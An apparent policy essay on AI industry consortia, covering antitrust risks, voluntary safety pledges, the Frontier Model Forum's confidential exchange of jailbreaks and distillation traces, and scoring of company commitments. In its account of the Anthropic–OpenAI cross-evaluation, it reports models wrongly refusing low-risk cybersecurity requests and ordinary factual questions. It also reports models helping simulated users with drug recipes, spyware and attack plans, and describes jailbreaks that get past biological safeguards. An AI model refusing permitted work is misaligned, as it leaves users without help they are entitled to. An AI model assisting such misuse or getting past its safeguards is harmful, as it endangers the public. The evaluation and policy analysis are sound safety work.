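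Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition site ProMarket about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, warns that a consortium's best practices could become industry standards even without a law and keep other companies out. If a government does adopt the rules, they may suit business because consumers are numerous and expensive to organise, so they tend to lose to companies in contests over regulation (Cooper, Pautler and Zywicki, 2018).

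In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller developer, cites credit rating agencies as a precedent. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as raters of bonds without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but the history shows how an outside evaluator can become a barrier and still do its job badly.

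Some large technology companies also own shares in AI developers they compete with. AI Central puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27%. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings, and Alphabet, which owns Google, recorded about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI. If a customer leaves Microsoft's own AI product and brings OpenAI $100 in profit, Microsoft's share is about $27. It gets nothing if the customer goes to an unconnected start-up. Microsoft therefore has less reason to compete with OpenAI, and more reason to welcome a rule that keeps the start-up out. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rent computing power to start-ups and would lose that business if the start-ups failed, which gives them some reason not to exclude them.

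Supporters can point out that leaders find it hard to shut others out. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the best model is very expensive, but that matching it six months later is cheap, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. This weakens the claim that leaders already have a secure monopoly, but it also makes a legal barrier more valuable to them, since they have little else to protect their lead. In 1990, the Cato Institute published a broader objection that theories about raising rivals' costs were no more valid than the discredited stories about predatory pricing.

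Whether safety rules protect incumbents depends more on their design than on theory. A rule that exempts companies below a certain revenue, as Amodei proposes, puts the cost of audits on the companies that can best afford it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes a bill that would put expensive duties on closed frontier developers and none on open models, which is the opposite of what a cartel of closed developers would want. But a revenue exemption helps a start-up only until it grows past the limit. If small developers keep growing past the limit and passing the audits, that will be good evidence that the rules do not protect incumbents. The critics' case will be much stronger if developers stay just below the limit or sell themselves to a larger company on reaching it.

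### Promises in place of laws

A promise is evidence that a company is careful only if a careless company would find it too expensive to make. A company can endorse the Dumfries House Principles, for example, without changing any product, so careless companies can endorse them as easily as careful ones. Both may then gain trust, and the careful companies have less reason to spend money on being careful.

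A subtler problem with company-funded research is that the funders can control the agenda without changing the findings. Suppose a consortium has ten proposed projects and money for four. Five of the ten could lead to conclusions that cost its members money, such as that they should pay for training data or accept liability for harm. If the funders choose four of the other five, every report can be honest and none will threaten their interests. Partnership on AI keeps its directors away from project outcomes, but they still oversee strategy, so its balanced board is a better protection against this problem. The Frontier Model Forum is more open to this criticism because its members both fund and run it.

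Opinion writers have made a similar charge about the evaluators. Townhall notes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic, also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. The American Conservative adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties are a good reason to want evaluators with other sources of income, but they do not show that any evaluator has softened a finding.

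According to the crowding-out argument, voluntary promises can displace legislation. After an accident, the public demands action, and companies offer a code of conduct before lawmakers can agree on a bill. Lawmakers have other business, so they accept the code and wait to see how it works. By the time it fails, the public has lost interest and the companies have built their products around the weaker rules. The argument is more serious if rules set in advance work better than lawsuits after the harm, as *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues about concentration in the AI industry. The code would then have displaced the more effective rules and left lawsuits as the remedy.

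Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* applies similar reasoning to passing a weak law before a strong one. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California took until September 2025 to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. If binding rules take as long as the light ones did, they will arrive after the danger they are meant to prevent. Gomez also rejects self-regulation, and said that solutions must come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). His own company still signed the voluntary Paris call.

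Supporters reply that early, modest steps make good laws possible. Transparency gives lawmakers evidence about which tests work, and Amodei warns that overly prescriptive legislation can turn into "safety theater". A consortium could also draft technical standards that a law later makes compulsory. This defence is reasonable, and Amodei's support for mandatory testing makes it hard to accuse him of using promises to avoid all regulation. Critics who say the same companies want both too much law and too little need to explain how both can be true. They could say that companies want whatever rules they can write themselves, which would explain why they support audits but say nothing about liability.

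The history of a few bills could be better evidence of whether industry codes crowd out legislation than general argument. If legislators withdrew or narrowed a bill and cited an industry code as the reason, that would support the crowding-out claim, especially if they did not return to the bill. Supporters of consortia would have the better case if statutes adopted a consortium's tests and added penalties. Counting laws would not help, since a country with an active consortium may also have more AI companies and more lawmakers interested in them.

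### The same mistake everywhere

Shared tools can lead companies to make the same mistakes. Suppose three lenders screen loan applications with different AI systems, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants. If the systems' errors are independent, all three lenders refuse 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of qualified applicants, or 100 out of 100,000. If the lenders use the same system, all three refuse the same 10%, or 10,000 people, even though each lender makes as many mistakes as before.

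Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, treat such exclusion as a separate worry. They show that when companies all use the same algorithm, the average quality of their decisions can also fall, even if the algorithm is better than what each company used before. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a more accurate algorithm available to both.

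Suppose the pool has three candidates, worth 10, 1 and 0 to an employer. A ranking is either correct or exactly backwards. A firm's own staff get it backwards 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff, and the algorithm gets it backwards 10% of the time. On average each firm gains the following.

| | Firm 2 uses its staff | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its staff | 5.14, 5.14 | 4.77, 5.77 |
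| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 5.77, 4.77 | 5.00, 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and get 5.00, less than the 5.14 they got with their own staff. The shared ranking is backwards 10% of the time, and then the first firm hires the worst candidate, the second hires the middling one, and nobody hires the best. With separate staff, the best candidate goes unhired only if both rankings are backwards, which happens 4% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off. They do not claim that every more accurate algorithm does this. In this example, one that was backwards only 5% of the time would leave both firms better off.

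If a consortium's members share training data, tests or filters, they could also share weaknesses. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that competition keeps the American AI industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and makes the country more resilient to surprises. Hugging Face met this kind of problem when closed tools refused its forensic work. Nobody has shown that a consortium made those tools alike, but a common filter for hacking requests would make such refusals more uniform.

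Raghavan has since become more relaxed about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that if there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be jobless however many algorithms the employers use. They also argue that discrimination is easier to find when there is only one algorithm. They accept that several independent algorithms make better use of information, but say that a company could, if it proves practical, combine them into one "ensemble" that does at least as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem serious there.

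Hiring is a poor guide to AI safety filters, though, because a filter has no fixed number of places to fill. It refuses every request that scores above its danger threshold, and refusing one user does not make room for another. Hedden and Raghavan grant that where each decision depends on a fixed threshold, more people get through somewhere if the algorithms differ. That helps honest users whom one filter has misjudged, but it also helps attackers. If three different filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, 27.1% of those requests will get past at least one filter. A shared filter with the same error rate would miss only 10%, but those requests would get through on all three systems.

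Sharing can also make each filter better. If 100,000 people each make an honest request to all three systems, a common filter that wrongly refuses 2% of requests makes 6,000 mistakes, while separate filters that wrongly refuse 10% make 30,000. But with the common filter, all three systems refuse 2,000 of those people, compared with 100 with separate filters. Which result is better depends on how badly a person needs at least one system to work.

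Researchers could measure this by giving the same requests to several companies' models before and after the companies adopt a shared filter. They would multiply the models' separate error rates to estimate how often all of them would fail together by chance, then compare that with how often they actually do. If joint failures stayed close to that chance rate, or fell along with the separate error rates, sharing would have done little harm. If joint failures rose towards the error rate of a single model, the companies would have replaced many small, scattered mistakes with fewer mistakes that users can't avoid by switching products.

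## Does sharing safety information change what companies do?

Shared warnings are meant to keep companies from repeating a rival's mistake, although sharing a filter can spread one. The Frontier Model Forum runs an exchange of such warnings among six of the largest developers. Participating companies have reasons to praise the exchange and to keep its contents secret, so most public evidence about its effects comes from the Forum itself.

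Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three mandates: to identify best practices for safety and security, to advance the science behind them, and to help industry, government, universities and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on the most serious risks, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its revenue was only $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, but its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by September 2026, many of them on how to test for dangerous abilities and when to add safeguards.

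### How the exchange works

All six companies had signed an agreement by March 2025, 20 months after that mandate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to settle what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. In trials, it had alerted researchers at other members to jailbreaks that Anthropic published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse, both of which the companies were making public anyway. The agreement also lets members exchange information they would not want to publish.

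| Category | Examples | One permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data | Repairing the same weakness in the recipient's own model |
| Threats | Groups trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the technical traces they leave | Improving systems that detect intruders |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human direction | Designing tests for the same ability |

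Suppose a tester at one member company finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's biological safeguards. The company does not have to report it, because the agreement is voluntary. If it does, the other five can try the method on their own models, improve their filters and add it to their safety tests. They can also use it to generate artificial training examples, provided that these close a known safety gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security.

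This restriction is hardest to apply to information about capabilities of concern. If a company learns that a rival's model has become very good at finding software flaws, it can write a test for that ability, but it will also plan its next model knowing that the ability is within reach. In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, knowing about rivals' progress can make developers less careful, so sharing this information could undo some of the benefit of sharing the rest. The Forum describes no audit of how recipients use what they receive and no penalty for misusing it.

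The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear regulators, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It has built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It also recommends that taking part should not create a legal duty to report to the authorities. This probably makes companies more candid, but officials may then learn of a problem later than a company's rivals do, or not at all. Helen Toner, who leads the research centre CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, thinks governments and the public need much of this information. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she argued that the results of tests for dangerous capabilities overlap little with trade secrets, so companies could disclose them without helping competitors much.

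The Forum's mandate included governments and civil society from the start, but in May 2026 only its six members were taking part in the sharing. It had said in February that it would try sharing with other frontier companies first. In June its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that policymakers had known relatively little about how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing, despite the long-standing trend. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) used this to argue for stronger channels between companies and government. Policymakers' lack of knowledge also suggests that the existing channels had not done enough to inform them.

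The three categories also do not clearly cover accidents in a company's own test environment, like the errors behind the July 2026 incidents, even though the Forum says that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than formal incident reports do. A warning from OpenAI or Anthropic, whichever noticed first, could have prompted the other to check its settings, but nothing the Forum had published by September shows whether either company sent one.

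### What the Forum says it has achieved

The Forum's claims became stronger between December 2025 and May 2026. Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, published in December, listed the agreement and a secure mechanism for using it as achievements. In February, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to improve their models. By May, the Forum was saying that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". All of these claims are self-reported, and the Forum does not name an improvement or a company that made one. It also does not say how many reports members exchanged, so outsiders cannot judge the scale of the sharing.

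The Forum has used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In November 2026 it released the first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking ability. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likens this to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that a rating combines scores for how much ability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A method that gives any novice detailed help would rate above one that takes an expert weeks and produces little, so a company short of staff would know which to fix first.

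Outsiders can at least inspect this scale, and they have until 21 December 2026 to comment on it. The Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. The announcement quotes executives from five of the six members praising the scale, but nobody from Meta. It is too early to say whether any company repairs serious faults sooner because of the scale.

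The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum helped to set up in late 2023, has produced the results that are easiest to check. The Forum's four founding companies, Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations contributed its $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025, for research on biological and cyber risks, AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum took over management of the fund from an outside body, the Meridian Institute, after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. This makes the critics' point about agendas more pressing, because an organisation that the companies control now manages the money for research into their products.

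One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The questions include original photographs and microscope images, and the non-profit SecureBio makes the test available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grant supported about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, which were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. These tests are better evidence of progress than a general claim, because other researchers can run them on each new model. But a developer can learn from a test that its model is dangerous and still release it. The Forum does not say which members run the virology test or whether a score has ever delayed a release.

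### Whom the distillation exchange protected

The publicly best-known use of the exchange also protects the companies' income. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carries an April 2026 Bloomberg report, the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid customers to use distillation to build a competing product.

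Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. SecurityBrief Asia adds that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with unrelated customer traffic and replaced banned accounts with new ones. A company looking at one account would therefore see little wrong. If Anthropic identifies the network and shares its technical traces, OpenAI can look for it among its own customers. Anthropic said in February that it was already sharing such traces with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

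The companies had money at stake. One anonymous person familiar with the findings said American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation was costing the developers billions of dollars a year in profit. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the exchange mainly as a defence of pricing power, since cheaper Chinese models are attracting businesses such as Pinterest and Airbnb. If the exchange succeeds, those businesses could have fewer or weaker alternatives to expensive American models.

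Meserole argues that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copy is an open-weight model, criminals can run it without anyone blocking their requests. Just Security warns that the Chinese military could also acquire these abilities. These harms would be serious, but their size depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. Toner found strong evidence that distillation was happening but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up. Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model, and Chinese researchers also make their own advances. The American companies had not yet shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

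The exchange could serve both purposes, though revenue probably explains the companies' urgency better. A dangerous model without safeguards is just as dangerous if its developer trained it from scratch, and stopping distillation does nothing about that model. Toner also warns that companies might take staff away from detecting cyberattacks to look for distillation, and that stricter checks would block some honest customers. She prefers measures that also catch other kinds of misuse. Sharing information about networks of fake accounts could be one, because hackers and fraudsters need accounts too. If companies used the information only against competitors, the public would benefit much less.

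Even when they faced a common commercial threat, the companies shared less than they might have. People familiar with the exchange told Bloomberg that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting it, and Toner heard privately that company lawyers were advising restraint. This suggests that legal caution, as well as rivalry, keeps companies from sharing some information.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

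In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models so that the other could complete its tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves and may not match how finished products such as ChatGPT behaved.

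In the largest part of Anthropic's work for *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without knowing which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues caution that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Clear differences between models are more informative.

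GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, they helped simulated users who wanted drug recipes, spyware or plans for terrorist attacks, usually after just a direct request. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 recommended risky investments to a 68-year-old retired widow who was worried about volatility, and calculated how much more she would pay in fees. Claude Opus 4 behaved in many of the same ways, but users often had to give it more elaborate excuses, and it helped less fully. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. In OpenAI's separate tests of resistance to jailbreaks, the Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini, although they matched o3 in one scenario after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader.

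The two companies measured different kinds of refusal. Anthropic counted cases in which a model wrongly turned down a low-risk request, often for ordinary cybersecurity work. This happened in about 4% of o3's conversations and less than 1% of Claude Sonnet 4's. OpenAI (2025) asked difficult factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers.

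Those results show why ethics and functionality need separate scores. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and answers 12 correctly and 18 falsely, while another declines 10 and answers 40 correctly and 50 falsely. The first model gives less than half as many false answers, but less than a third as many correct ones. The actual Claude models were not very accurate when they did answer, so declining solved only part of the problem.

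The comparison was not entirely even. OpenAI had built one set of tests, on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's requests, by looking for weaknesses in its own models. Claude models slightly outperformed o3 on these tests, but they may have had weaknesses that the tests did not cover. Anthropic used a Claude model to do the scoring. Neither company claimed to rank the models precisely.

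It is less clear that the exercise changed either company's models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved on misuse, flattery of users and false answers, three areas the tests had covered. But it launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing ended, which left little time for the results to affect its training. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and it credited part of the improvement on misuse to its own training method. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results taught Anthropic about limitations in its models, but they did not name a change that followed.

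The exercise had a clearer effect on how the companies test. Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had improved its evaluation tools. At about the same time, it was releasing some of its test materials to other developers. OpenAI valued Anthropic's unusual scenarios, some of which tested whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing, and concluded that more standardised tools would make another round easier. The published findings also gave customers information about both companies' models, which the Forum's confidential exchange cannot do.

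### What sharing among banks and security firms suggests

Banks and security firms shared warnings long before AI developers did, often through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which serves a single industry. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a similar centre for AI, partly to deal with distillation. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in this, but companies may well be quicker to use a channel they already trust.

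Security firms' regular sharing suggests that they find it useful, but it does not show how many attacks sharing prevents. Even if sharing works well in finance, we should expect slower and less certain results among AI developers. A bank that receives the internet address of a server used by criminals can block it within minutes, and the address reveals almost nothing about the bank that sent it. An AI developer that receives a jailbreak must first test whether it works on its own model. The developer may then have to retrain the model or tighten a filter without refusing too many honest users.

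The number of warnings sent is a poor measure of success. Suppose members send 100 reports in a year, each to the other five companies, which makes 500 deliveries. If 60% describe a weakness that the recipient also has, and half of those are new to the recipient, 150 deliveries are useful. If recipients fix 40% of these weaknesses before an attacker uses them, the exchange produces 60 timely repairs. Now suppose members send 1,000 reports and overwhelm the staff who read them. There are now 1,500 useful deliveries, but if recipients act on only 3% of them in time, the exchange produces 45 repairs. The Forum recognises this danger and advises companies to share a few useful signals instead of a large volume.

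The Forum could publish these figures each year without naming the company behind any report. For each of the three categories, it could give the number of reports sent, how many recipients found the same problem, how many made a change and how long the changes took. A separate count for distillation would show whether the exchange mostly protects revenue. If companies often act on warnings about biological or cyber misuse that does not reduce their sales, the case that the exchange protects the public will be much stronger. Evaluators with access inside the companies, like those Amodei proposes, could check the figures against internal records.

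Independent testers could also measure the effect of sharing on the models. Suppose that, on the day a member reports a jailbreak, the same method works on 60% of the other members' models and 60% of outsiders' models. Ninety days later it works on 10% of members' models and 45% of outsiders'. Sharing might account for that 35-point difference, but members may repair faults faster anyway, because the Forum admits only companies with a safety record. The Forum plans to share with other frontier companies, which would let testers check for this. They could measure how quickly a company repaired newly reported jailbreaks before it gained access, and again a year later. If companies still waiting for access improved just as much, that would be evidence against an effect from sharing.

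## Do jointly written ethical commitments bind the companies that sign them?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide for themselves whether to report a jailbreak, and companies that sign ethical pledges are usually just as free to decide whether to keep them. Most of these pledges are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law or contract enforces. Such a promise can still bind a company if it leads the company to do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. This test is demanding because a company that promises only what it already does can keep its word without changing anything.

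### Guidance that nobody audits

Partnership on AI set out in 2016 to study the effects of AI and agree on best practices. When it admitted its first Chinese member, the search company Baidu, Partnership on AI (2018) spoke of bringing together diverse voices to realise the promise of AI and reduce its problems. By then it had more than 70 members, Dai reported in the South China Morning Post. These aims did not oblige members to follow any rules.

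Partnership on AI's most detailed guidance concerns synthetic media. Its *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) contains 20 recommended practices, which draw on four years of work with companies, news organisations, academics and civil society, and on feedback from more than 100 stakeholders. The human rights organisation WITNESS took part from the start and says it wanted the guidance to reflect threats that at-risk communities around the world had identified (WITNESS, 2023). Some practices apply to companies that build the tools, some to people who create with them, and others to the platforms and publishers that distribute the results.

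The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. For instance, platforms should disclose synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. If a platform carries 10,000 synthetic videos and its detector is confident about only 1,000, it can leave the other 9,000 unlabelled and still follow the practice. Buying a better detector that is confident about 8,000 would only give it more videos to label.

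Organisations that formally joined the framework, ten of them at its launch, agreed to take part in discussions and contribute one case example a year. Partnership on AI said it would not audit or certify anybody. Partnership on AI (2024) calls the framework a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it. That is slight evidence against the critics' fear that industry codes displace laws, at least as far as this consortium's intentions go.

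In the first case studies, which Partnership on AI announced on the framework's first anniversary, OpenAI described how it was building disclosure into images from its DALL-E generator, and the voice-cloning company Respeecher explained how it prevents misuse. Each organisation wrote its own account, so the collection probably favours what went well. By June 2025, 18 supporters had contributed. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, drew recommendations from these cases but warned that the sample was small. They urged companies to agree on which edits need disclosure, use the same signals across platforms, publish regular compliance reports and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. This advice suggests that companies were not already doing all of these things. They also wanted policymakers to consider strict disclosure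 rules for synthetic media in elections.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2020 after about a year. In its letter, it complained that civil society had a shrinking role and that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also wanted a ban on facial recognition, while PAI had published educational material on the technology but taken no position on its use, according to VentureBeat. They would have disagreed about a ban even if the companies had listened more carefully, so the letter is only partly evidence that the companies ignored their critics. Still, a consortium that includes both the companies that develop a technology and the groups that want to ban it is unlikely to call for a ban.

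Baidu had left a few months earlier. *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020) reports that the company cited the cost of membership and financial pressure. Knight estimates that each corporate member paid a low to mid six-figure fee. A fee of $350,000 would have been about 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, which makes cost a rather weak explanation, and US-China relations were worsening at the time. Baidu said it was discussing renewal. Whatever its real reason, it could leave without penalty. No other Chinese company had joined.

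### What the Munich signers reported

The Munich accord on elections was easier to check because its signers set an end date. Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, announced it on 16 February 2024 and promised "reasonable precautions" against AI-made election deception, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery*. The number of signers later rose to 27.

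*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) lists eight steps for the companies to take "through 2024". They would develop ways of marking AI-made content, assess their models for risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms and deal with what they found. They would also share tools and good practice, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and help to educate voters. Several steps are promises to try, with verbs such as "seeking" and "working toward". The accord does not cover models for research or models mainly for business customers.

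Signers then had three chances to report their progress, according to *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% of the companies gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's own website in September, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center in December. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight promises. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

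These figures measure how well companies reported, not how well they behaved. For *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center accepted companies' claims as true. In 65.5% of the cases where it marked a promise as unmet, the reason was that the company had filed no report. Google's ratings for educating the public varied with what it wrote, though its work presumably did not differ between its two reports. It told Warner about election information panels and €25 million of funding, and the reviewers rated the promise as met. On the accord's website it wrote more generally about supporting media literacy, and the same promise earned only a partial rating.

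The accord also did not cover AI-written text, though criminals and propagandists were already using chatbots. The Brennan Center had objected to this omission from the beginning, and Just Security later criticised the lack of concrete benchmarks. The Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. That cannot show that the accord worked, because nobody knows how much deception there would have been without it, and the companies had not agreed on a common measure, such as the share of fake videos they removed within a day.

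### Scoring the White House commitments

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments made broader promises and received closer scrutiny. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered safety testing, information sharing, security, rewards for outsiders who report faults, marking AI-made content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

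The July version of the text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a model that equalled the best of them without taking on any obligations. The September version instead applied to models more powerful than the signer's own most advanced one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set this limit aside and looked at each company's main model. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

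The companies scored an average of 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some items were much easier to score on than others.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports on what its models can do | 16 |
| Membership of a body for sharing information | 16 |
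| Private information sharing with other companies | 9 |
| Safety tests that cover every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Private information sharing with government | 2 |
| A trust and safety team with enough resources or authority | 2 |
| Support for efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. Any company that sells a model wants to describe what it can do. All 16 earned the point for membership by belonging to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. The average for marking AI-made content was also high, at 92.2%, but companies that made no images or audio passed automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 83.9%, though this score does not measure whether the labels protect anyone.

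The worst results concerned the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference matches three points for Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the summary among the companies with none. A company with a low score might still protect its weights well and say little about how, because a description could help a thief. But for every item on this list, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

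The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Two of the 30 questions favored members because they covered private information sharing with other companies and membership of a body that shares information on risks, but leaving them out only shrinks the gap from about 34 points to about 30. Selection is a better explanation for the gap than any effect of membership, given what the Forum requires of applicants. The first seven signers also outscored the September group, by 69.0% to 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues think the early signers' ordinary practices probably fitted the commitments better to begin with.

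The study can also score a single company too low or too high. A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

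Most importantly, nobody had scored the same companies on the same questions before July 2023, so we cannot tell which of OpenAI's 25 points it earned because of its promise. Anthropic has since published a page listing what it has done on each of its commitments. If companies also gave the date each practice began, readers could at least rule out those that predate the signing.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

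In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments, but the Seoul group was more international and included Mistral, Naver, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The companies promised to manage risks better, be more accountable and be more open with outsiders.

The Seoul commitments center on safety frameworks, in which each company sets out the severe risks it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed, but the Forum requires them to publish such guidelines anyway, so the other ten signers took on more by signing.

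Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. A developer might promise to stop training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has specific protections. If it later replaced "stop training" with "consider further protections", it would still have a published framework, so a yes-or-no score for having one would not change. An outside reviewer would need to compare the versions and check whether the old rule would have delayed any release that the new one allowed. Timing would matter too, because a company that relaxes a limit just before its next model would cross it has shown that the limit did not bind.

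### What happened in the chemical industry

AI companies have been making joint promises for only a decade, but chemical companies have done so for longer, and researchers have better data on them. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, found that trade associations impose them when the public thinks an industry is dangerous or cannot control itself. The American chemical industry was in that position in the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with the Responsible Care programme, which all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as emergency planning, pollution and worker safety.

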